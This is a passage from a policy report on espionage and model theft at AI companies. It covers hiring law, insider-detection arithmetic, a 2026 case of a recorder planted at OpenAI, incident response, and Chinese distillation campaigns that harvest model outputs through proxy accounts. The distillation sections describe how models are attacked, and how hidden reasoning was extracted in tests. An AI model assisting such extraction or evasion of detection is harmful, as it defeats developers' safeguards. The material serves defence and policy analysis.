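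These precautions cost little, and OpenAI had reason to take the threat seriously even before the October arrest over a hidden recorder. There is no public evidence on how well the training works, and it might prepare people for the wrong kind of approach. In one story OpenAI uses, foreign spies sent a blonde woman, then a redhead, then a young man to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. Ding's path to Beijing began with a recruiter and a series of job interviews, which most engineers would consider normal. Training should probably spend more time on consulting offers that gradually lead to questions about an employer's systems, and give staff someone to tell who won't assume the worst.

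### Legal limits on employers

An American company worried about Chinese espionage can't simply stop hiring Chinese people. Employers generally may not make hiring or firing decisions because of citizenship, immigration status or national origin, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bars decisions based on national origin, as JD Supra's *Export Control HR Pitfalls to Avoid* notes.

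The protection against citizenship discrimination covers US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents, among others (Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision*). It does not cover people on temporary work visas, so a company has more freedom to decline to sponsor a visa. But the ban on national-origin discrimination protects them too, so a lab that sponsors visas for Indian and French researchers but refuses every Iranian would risk a lawsuit.

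An employer can insist on citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It can therefore keep foreign citizens off a Secret project, but that doesn't let it keep them off the team that looks after the original weights. Export controls don't give it a general justification either. They may require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with some foreign employees, but they don't regulate hiring, and they treat permanent residents, as Ding was from 2021, like citizens. Hogan Lovells' *US export controls compliance while avoiding immigration related discrimination* notes that the Justice Department announced an enforcement action against General Motors in 2023, partly over its treatment of permanent residents.

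Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report from a screening firm must first tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. If it plans to reject them because of the report, it must give them a copy beforehand. A lab can make consent a condition of employment, so this is mostly paperwork for new recruits. For existing staff, the company should make sure the original permission covers later checks. California, where several leading labs are based, bars most employers from asking about criminal convictions before a conditional job offer and from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts.

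The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detector tests, with a few exemptions set out in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2006* (2024). A company may ask an employee to take a polygraph during an investigation into a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the property and the company reasonably suspects they were involved. It must first put its grounds in writing. Google could probably have met these conditions for Ding by the end of December 2023, but it couldn't have tested his whole department.

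Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for national defense and security*, the federal government may give lie detector tests in counterintelligence work to any employee of a Defense Department contractor, with or without a clearance. An uncleared engineer at an AI lab with a Pentagon contract could therefore be covered. Only the government may give tests under this exemption, so a contractor can't use it to test its own employees. The exemption removes one legal obstacle to testing but doesn't require anyone to take a test.

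### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are insiders. It has a test that flags 90% of insiders and only 1% of everyone else, which is far better than any real method is likely to manage. The test flags 4.5 of the five insiders on average. It also flags about 50 of the 4,995 honest employees. The share of flags that are right is then

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

or about one in twelve. If the company had only one insider, it would be about one in 57. The test isn't at fault here. Honest employees outnumber insiders so heavily that even a small error rate among them swamps the correct flags.

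In 2003, the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for polygraphs. If ten of 10,000 government employees were spies and the test were set to catch eight of them, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail.

The company's response to a flag therefore matters more than the flag. If it suspends everyone the test flags, it loses about 11 honest engineers for each insider. If an analyst discreetly reviews each person's recent file transfers instead, the 55 reviews take perhaps a couple of weeks, and most of the 50 honest employees will never know about them. If the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, applying a second, equally accurate test to the flagged people would make about nine in ten of the remaining flags correct. In practice, their mistakes are often related. For example, an engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai may trigger both a travel alert and a login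 alert.

The same arithmetic helps explain how Google missed so much. According to testimony in Ding's trial, the software that tracks uploads and downloads on its devices records about six million events a day. A rule that wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would still produce 60 false alarms daily. Detection is easier when few people have access to the weights. If only 200 people do, the test yields about two false flags, and the company could examine all 200 people closely. It would still have to worry about the other 4,800, who could steal other things or reveal what they know.

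### What the government could add

| What the company wants to know | What it can do | What takes government powers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant's history genuine? | Check degrees, employers and court records, with consent | Compare it with visa and border records |
| Has a foreign service approached someone? | Ask staff to report approaches | Search intelligence files |
| Is someone copying secrets? | Examine work devices and network logs | Seize personal devices and search private accounts, with a warrant |
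| Does someone have a secret second job? | Search public records, and ask | Obtain bank and tax records by legal order |
| Is a suspect about to flee? | Notice a resignation or a burst of downloads | Find flight bookings and stop the person at the airport, if there are legal grounds |

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers help with "personnel vetting", which is most interesting for the right-hand column. The White House memorandum gives agencies no new legal power over staff who hold no clearance, but some kinds of help would still be easy to give. An agency could train a lab's recruiters to recognise suspicious applications, or tell the lab which startups, recruitment firms and talent programmes have ties to a foreign service. Talent programmes offer specialists money or posts to bring their knowledge to a country, and Ding applied to one in Shanghai. The lab could then check its applicants against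 this information without giving the agency their names.

Checking employees' names against government records is harder. An employee could sign a form that lets an agency search its records and report back to the company. This written consent would address much of the objection under the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what agencies may disclose about citizens and permanent residents. But intelligence agencies have separate rules on handling information about Americans, and the FBI generally needs a specific law before it can run a criminal-record check for a private employer. Consent also means little if employees would lose their jobs for refusing.

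If the agency's result comes from an intercept, it might tell the company only that there is "a concern" about a researcher, and the company couldn't tell her why. If the company dismissed her, she could sue for discrimination, and it would have no evidence to show the court. A person who is refused a security clearance can normally see the reasons and appeal, but an uncleared employee would have no such right unless somebody created one.

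The Supreme Court ruled on a similar case, *Greene v. McElroy*, in 1959. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a defence contractor, lost his clearance, and therefore his job, because of statements by people he was not allowed to confront. The court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised this procedure. A single phrase about "assisting" companies doesn't look like explicit authorisation either, though a purely voluntary scheme would be easier to defend.

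Congress has already authorised vetting of private-sector workers. Dockworkers need a government security check to enter secure areas of American ports unescorted, and staff at nuclear power plants undergo FBI criminal-record checks. These checks look mainly for criminals and terrorists, so they would not have identified a Google engineer who was in contact with a recruiter on WeChat. Port workers can appeal if they fail the check, which is a good model for any vetting scheme at AI companies, including the compulsory ones that some legislators want.

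A company can't get clearances for its whole staff, but it can reasonably ask now for advice, a list of suspect organisations, and perhaps name checks done with consent on the small group with access to the weights. It should get written answers on the legal basis for any name check and on what happens when the result is wrong.

### Vetting by origin and the China Initiative

All of this makes Chinese-born researchers nervous, with some reason. In 2018, under the first Trump administration, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, as The Wire China recounts. Many of these cases were about failing to disclose ties on grant forms, not spying. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang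 Chen of MIT in 2022. The Biden administration ended the initiative that year.

Critics fear that vetting at AI companies would repeat these mistakes and drive talent away. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to the Wall Street Journal. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent and reported in 2023 that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried academics were probably more likely to reply, which would inflate that figure, but even half of it would be serious for a lab that competes with Chinese firms for the same people. In Ding's case, Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still called Ding's conduct "brazen" at sentencing.

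Origin is also a very poor test. Suppose that the company with 5,000 staff and five insiders has 1,500 foreign nationals and, to favour the test, that four of the insiders are among them. Only one in 375 foreign nationals would then be an insider, and suspecting them all would still miss the fifth. The fifth might be someone like Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter. He passed on private information about the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

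It is better to vet employees by access and conduct than by nationality. Everyone who can copy a model's weights gets the same checks, wherever they were born, and a person's actions trigger alerts. Under this approach, Google would have had ample reason to investigate Ding based on his bulk exports, uploads to a personal account, false badge records and undisclosed company, none of which depended on his nationality.

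Conduct rules don't fully answer the case for stricter vetting. Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives who still live in China, so a foreign intelligence service may find some employees easier to approach than others. Conduct rules can also affect people unequally, since a restriction on travel to China falls mostly on staff with parents there. Instead of restricting travel, a company could lend every traveller a clean laptop. It could also promise that anyone who reports pressure on their family will keep their job. An engineer who expects to be fired for reporting pressure has a reason to hide it, and the company may then find out only from its logs, or not at all.

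## Responding to a suspected spying incident

When a company finds a strange entry in its logs or a recorder in a meeting room, it has to decide whom to tell and how long to let the suspect continue. If it confronts him at once, he may destroy evidence and the company may never learn who else was involved, but if it waits, he may take more information. OpenAI faced this choice in autumn 2026, when its staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room while the suspect was still working there.

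### The OpenAI case

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). These are the main events that followed:

- About 28 September 2026: someone installed the recorder, by OpenAI's later reckoning.
- About 30 September: OpenAI staff found it.
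- 5 October: a camera that OpenAI had since added to the room filmed Alfozan going in and apparently looking for the recorder. He also left a bag in another room, and security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder in it.
- 9 October: the FBI arrested him.
- 13 October: the Justice Department announced the case, and Alfozan appeared in court.

Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept speech. The charge, which is not espionage, carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", Mint reported. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

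On 24 November a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Responding to the wider suspicions, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". He ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked the court the next day to reverse the release order, arguing that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. A hearing on that request was due on 3 December, but no ruling had been reported by 5 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

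The evidence about Saudi involvement is suggestive but ambiguous. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, describes prosecutors' claims that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, in August and September. They also claim that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI firm. But Alfozan associated openly with people who connect Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia, and the minister had attended a round table that he hosted. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. The contacts alone prove little. His questions about meetings he had no part in are harder to explain, but prosecutors have not publicly shown that he gave a recording to anyone.

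### Preserving evidence without alerting the suspect

The company should first tell only a few people about the suspected incident, perhaps the head of security, a lawyer and one or two investigators. They should keep the investigation off the company's ordinary chat and calendars. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings*, the engineer, Alfozan, had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the leadership sat. An insider with a tool like that could quickly find a meeting called "device investigation".

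Next, the investigators should stop any automatic deletion of logs, camera footage and badge records, and make copies. If they find a device, they should photograph it, note everyone who handles it and leave the technical examination to specialists, because a defence lawyer will ask whether the company altered it. A hidden camera can help, but in California it should record video without sound. State law generally forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees, so secretly recording sound could be an offence.

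Waiting gave OpenAI stronger evidence. The conference room had no camera when the recorder was planted, so the company had footage of Alfozan only near the room, on nearly a dozen occasions, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Five days later it had footage of him inside, and a second recorder in a bag with his ID. Waiting was also risky, because by then he had reason to think someone had found the first recorder, and he could have wiped his files or left the country in the four days before his arrest.

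A recorder does limited damage once a company knows about it, because executives can meet somewhere else. But if model weights are leaving the network, the company should cut the connection immediately, even if this warns the suspect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a thief could send out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

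### Working out whether government information is involved

The company must also find out quickly what the suspect could access, because this determines whom it has to notify and by when. The table lists the deadlines most likely to apply to an AI company.

| What happened | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident on a cleared defence contractor's classified system | Defense Department | Immediately |
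| Actual, probable or possible espionage at a cleared company | FBI in writing, with a copy to DCSA | Promptly |
| Cyber incident affecting protected defence information on the company's own network | Defense Department, through its online portal | 72 hours after discovery |
| Breach of personal data in the EU or Britain, unless it is unlikely to harm anyone | Data protection regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware |
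| Theft of weights from a company that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office | 5 days after becoming aware |
| Cyber incident that matters to investors in a company listed in the United States | The public, through a securities filing | 4 business days after the company judges it material |

The 72-hour rule for defence information comes from a standard clause in Defense Department contracts. The 72 hours start when the company discovers the incident, not when it finishes investigating, so the first report will usually be incomplete. The company must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting, in case the Pentagon wants to examine them. Subcontractors have the same duty.

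The clause defines a cyber incident as something done through computer networks. That would include an engineer copying controlled unclassified information to a private account, but probably not a recorder in a meeting room, even if people there discussed defence work. A company that finds a recorder should consult the government official who manages the contract.

If the rule had applied at OpenAI, the deadline would have fallen on about Saturday 3 October, two days before the camera filmed Alfozan. Because the report isn't public, a company in that position can report on time and still keep watching the suspect, as long as the suspect isn't one of the people who see its incident reports.

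The gap in the table is the theft of weights from a company without government contracts. That company may have no duty to report the theft to any American authority. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A 2022 federal law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report to CISA within 72 hours, so a large developer should ask its lawyers whether CISA's rules cover it.

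### Calling the FBI and DCSA

A company should call its FBI field office as soon as it can explain in a few sentences why it suspects a crime, normally within a day. An early call doesn't oblige the FBI to do anything, and the agents can tell the company what not to touch. The arguments for waiting longer are that the suspicion may be a mistake, which could put an innocent engineer under federal investigation, and that the company gives up some control by calling.

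OpenAI itself found the recorder, traced it to one employee with the help of its own AI models, and installed the camera before referring the matter to the FBI. The date of the referral does not appear to be public.

Only the FBI could search Alfozan's personal devices without his consent. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and sorted AI-generated transcripts by date. His phone held pictures of a confidential "strategic partnership" document.

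These searches also suggested that the recording had gone on longer than it first appeared. A recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have captured about two days of sound. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had more than 160 hours, from dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, according to Antena 3. If they are right, he started well before 28 September, the installation date OpenAI gave. A company shouldn't assume that the first evidence it finds marks the start of the leak.

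Without the FBI, a company can only ask to see an employee's personal phone. OpenAI did this in a separate inquiry in 2026, when it suspected three safety researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security officers examined the phones and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Asking for a phone also alerts a suspect to the investigation, and a real spy could refuse or erase its contents first.

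Once the FBI is involved, the company's lawyers should keep a record of who asked for each search. Courts generally treat a search that a company makes for its own reasons as private. If agents asked for the search, a court may treat it as a government search that needed a warrant, and may exclude the evidence.

A cleared company should also tell DCSA whether the suspect holds a clearance. A company without a clearance has no reason to call DCSA.

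OpenAI handled an earlier incident differently. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where employees discussed their research and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI because they believed that no customer information had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The incident became public in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

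The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they had little way to check. The FBI could have compared the hacker's methods and internet addresses with evidence from other cases and with intelligence, and perhaps warned other labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak and denied that his security concerns were the reason.

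### Agreeing who controls the timing

After the company calls the FBI, agents may want the suspect to stay in his job until they have enough evidence for a warrant, or until he contacts whoever is directing him. But if he is still stealing, each extra day harms the company. The FBI has no general power to make a company keep someone on its staff, and the company can't make the FBI arrest anyone, so they have to agree on how long he stays.

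The company and the FBI should agree early on which events would mean they stop waiting and act. For example, the company might cut off the suspect's access without asking the FBI first if he resigns or tries to open the model weights, and the FBI might promise to call the company if it learns that he has booked a flight abroad. The company should name one person to make these decisions, and the FBI should name one agent who answers the phone at night.

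Nine days passed at OpenAI between the discovery and the arrest. That looks about right for a recorder, since moving the meetings would have stopped most of the loss. But a quick arrest may come before agents know the suspect's motive. If Alfozan had a handler, which nobody has shown, the arrest probably ended the best chance to watch them communicate.

### Cutting access and dismissing the suspect

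The company can reduce the damage before it confronts anyone. It should first remove the suspect's access to whatever would be most harmful to lose, usually the model weights and training code. He will notice if only his access is removed, so the company can announce a routine review of permissions and remove them for his whole team. Some engineers will lose a day's work, but that is a minor loss.

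The company should cut the suspect's remaining access all at once, at the moment of the arrest or the first interview. This includes disabling his badge, laptop, email and cloud accounts, and changing any passwords he shares with colleagues. Any AI agents running under his login will keep running unless someone stops them. Reception also needs his name and photograph so that nobody lets him in as a visitor.

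Dismissal can normally wait until the arrest, because an employee who loses his job early has little reason to stay in the country or answer questions. OpenAI fired Alfozan on the day of his arrest, Engadget reports. If an arrest is weeks away and the company is unwilling to have the suspect in the building, paid leave is a compromise, although it will still alert him.

An American employer usually doesn't need proof of a crime to dismiss someone. It should give reasons that it can document, such as entering a room without permission, and that have nothing to do with where the employee was born. It should avoid the word "spy", which could lead to a defamation claim. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, so Saudi applicants and other Middle Eastern staff will have paid attention to how the company explained itself. The three safety researchers say they never received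 a written explanation of what they had mishandled, which made it easier for them to argue that OpenAI had other motives.

### Telling customers and the public

Some customers should hear about the incident before the public does. If a suspect recorded a meeting with a government department or a business partner, that organisation can't start working out what it gave away until it is told. But every extra person who knows may alert the suspect. The company can usually resolve this by telling affected customers on the day of the arrest, or earlier if the FBI agrees.

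Companies with government customers will often do best to let the Justice Department announce the incident first, as OpenAI did. Listed companies have less freedom because of the four-day rule, but for cyber incidents only, the attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This may well be accurate, but OpenAI didn't say what the recordings contained. By late November, prosecutors had said that he recorded at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. A company that comments early should say which systems it has checked and that the investigation continues, then correct the record when it learns more.

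### Chatbot records as evidence

Unlike a weapons maker, an AI company may have records of the suspect's private conversations with its product. Prosecutors cite prompts about recording devices from a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse, according to Help Net Security. They say some of the prompts matched the recorder OpenAI found, and that the account shared identifiers with Alfozan's own. If they use the prompts at trial, they will still have to persuade a jury of who typed them.

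It is unclear whether OpenAI searched the account itself or the FBI obtained the records with a warrant. The difference matters for privacy because, if the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI could read the conversations of a suspect's family while also being the alleged victim of the crime. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers may disclose about their users' messages, but it has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, which OpenAI could perhaps have relied on.

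It isn't settled whether the Act covers chatbots. On 3 December, in the same federal district, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of a Canadian mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). That was a civil dispute about sealing court records, in which OpenAI argued for secrecy. A year earlier, another judge refused to reconsider an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs in a lawsuit by newspapers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

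A company that wants to search its users' conversations in a spying case should write the rules in advance. Searching its own records is faster than waiting for a warrant, which could matter if someone is about to steal model weights. But a foreign ministry or a bank that uses the same chatbot will want to know when the company's security staff can read its conversations. A sensible rule would leave searches of personal accounts to the FBI, with a warrant, except in an emergency, and require a senior lawyer to approve each exception in writing.

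## Working with agencies against large-scale copying of models

An AI company's own records are also the main evidence when a foreign developer copies its model by distillation. The developer trains on answers it gets through customer accounts, so every request passes through the victim's servers. It doesn't have to recruit an employee or break into a network. Google had to search through 19 months of logs to find what Ding had taken, but a company that looks for distillation already has the developer's questions and the model's answers.

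AI companies have difficulty identifying who is copying their models because an account may carry a false name and belong to a reseller in a third country. The FBI can obtain bank records, and the NSA may have intercepted messages between the people who run the accounts, so the agencies can better determine whether a government is involved. During 2026, both the companies and the agencies published some of what they knew.

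### Anthropic's disclosure

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account, which wouldn't look strange for a busy programmer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers used commercial proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

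Anthropic recognised the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. Coordinated groups sent huge numbers of very similar requests, all aimed at the few abilities most useful for training another model. Anthropic then compared internet addresses and other technical data, and says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. A company can therefore sometimes identify who is responsible without government help. However, Anthropic described its evidence without publishing it, so outsiders have to take the attribution partly on trust.

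Anthropic also caught MiniMax before the Chinese company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Warnings between companies have to arrive about that quickly to be of much use.

### The White House memorandum

Two months later, on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The memorandum officially backed companies' accusations of industrial-scale copying. Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence about foreign campaigns with AI companies, according to The Next Web. The government would also encourage developers to share more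 information with one another and help them detect the copying, Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports.

NSTM-4 is a policy statement and came with no sanctions. The think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the White House should add specific ways to hold the culprits accountable. Asia Times quotes Kratsios acknowledging that the copies do not match the original's full performance. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

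No agency has said publicly what intelligence it gave to companies under the memorandum, if any.

### The September advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published far more detail in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

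| Company | When, according to the agencies | American models it copied from | Abilities it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
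| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding, carrying out tasks as an agent |
| Z.AI, also known as Zhipu | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Reasoning |

Some of this clearly came from the companies. For example, the agencies repeat that MiniMax switched models within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also describe how the Chinese developers ran their operations, including central software that chose the cheapest route for each request. An American provider would struggle to see that from its own logs, so the agencies probably had other sources too. Their most useful addition was a single account covering four American developers, each of which had seen mainly its own customers.

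The details need some care. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until late September. DeepSeek updated both models during the year, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind, but the copying period they give still ended before Sonnet 4.5 was released. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on.

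The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. The scale shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. Moonshot has attributed the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's architecture and denied that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

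The agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role, the question that matters most for counterintelligence. They said the government "likely" knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is an inference about what the government knew, not a claim that it directed the campaigns. The agencies have not shown that a Chinese intelligence service ran any of them. For now, the evidence fits campaigns that commercial rivals ran and Beijing tolerated.

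### What the agencies ask companies to do

They recommend three immediate steps. The first is to improve detection, for example by looking for new accounts that go straight to maximum use or subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer could need. The leading developers were already doing much of this.

A second measure is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is worth less. Companies would not tell them, because a distiller who knew would move to another account. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want companies to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently and tell them about changes. But The Next Web notes that an ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and have no way to know.

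The size of that problem depends on the error rate. Anthropic says its safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but it isn't clear whether this refers to accounts or requests. Suppose it refers to accounts, and a provider has 10 million honest customers and 24,000 fraudulent accounts, of which it detects 90%. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and up to 10,000 honest customers, so about two-thirds of the flags would be right. Flags for insiders would be right much less often, because spies on the staff are far rarer than distillers' accounts. Still, thousands of honest customers would be paying for answers that the company had deliberately made worse.

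Under NSPM-11, vendors need the government's approval to degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A defence contractor that suddenly starts a large project could look a lot like a distiller, so a company with military customers should keep a list of its government accounts, including those that reach it through resellers, and exempt them from any silent changes.

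Openly blocking the copying avoids most of these difficulties, and companies have made progress with it. Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99% (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). OpenAI reports in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that its simulated attackers recovered a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both results give some support to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who argued in July that technology could solve the problem (Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026)).

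But they mostly concern the hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. A paying customer still gets the answers and could train a model on them. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is also hard to stop third parties from selling conversations. The provider can't block an account that belongs to a real customer who later sells the transcripts.

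The third step is for model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, because a campaign spread across all of them may look small to each. SecureWorld points out that the agencies didn't specify who would convene this exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. The advisory is also public, so the six Chinese companies can read it, and any information that would still help catch them has to be shared privately.

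### Why rivals hesitate to share

One reason is competition law, since companies that agree to refuse the same customer can be accused of running a boycott. Lawyers get nervous when rivals discuss their customers at all, and events in 2026 have added to their worries. In September, AI users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. When AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

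Both disputes are about slowing down AI development, which is very different from warning a rival about a fake account. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The safest arrangement is probably for companies to share signs of abuse but not prices or business plans, and for each to decide for itself whether to close an account. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share signs of a cyber attack may not help, because it excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service.

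Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Customers put medical questions, source code and legal drafts into chatbots, and a proxy service mixes their requests with the distillers'. A company that handed over a suspicious network's full logs could expose thousands of people who had only bought cheap access. It can avoid most of this exposure by sharing internet addresses, payment patterns and descriptions of the requests instead of the conversations. Some of that information still counts as personal data, particularly in Europe, so the company should state in its terms of service that it may pass on signs of abuse.

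Rivalry also discourages companies from sharing warnings. A warning reveals which of a company's abilities others most want to copy, and perhaps that its defences failed. It also helps a competitor, which may not share warnings in return. A mistaken warning could make an honest startup lose access to every leading model at once, so a company that receives a warning should check it against its own records before acting.

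Despite all this, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while the others declined to comment. Anthropic has said it sends technical indicators directly to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It also publishes threat reports, partly so that other developers can recognise similar patterns (Anthropic (2026)). A small developer outside these arrangements may have only the published reports, unless somebody sets up a sharing centre, as some policy proposals suggest.

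No agency runs a public channel just for distillation. A company can take evidence to its FBI field office, and a defence contractor can also use the NSA's threat intelligence service. A firm without a defence contract could cite section 4(c) of NSPM-11, since distillation is the only threat that section names. The firm should ask a question the agency can answer briefly, such as whether a payment company that appears on 300 suspicious accounts has known ties to a Chinese developer or the Chinese military.

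### Whether it is theft

Chinese officials reject the accusation. After the advisory, the embassy in Washington called it a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman called the accusations "unfounded" (Lyngaas, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). In July, Chinese regulators privately told American officials in Chengdu that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

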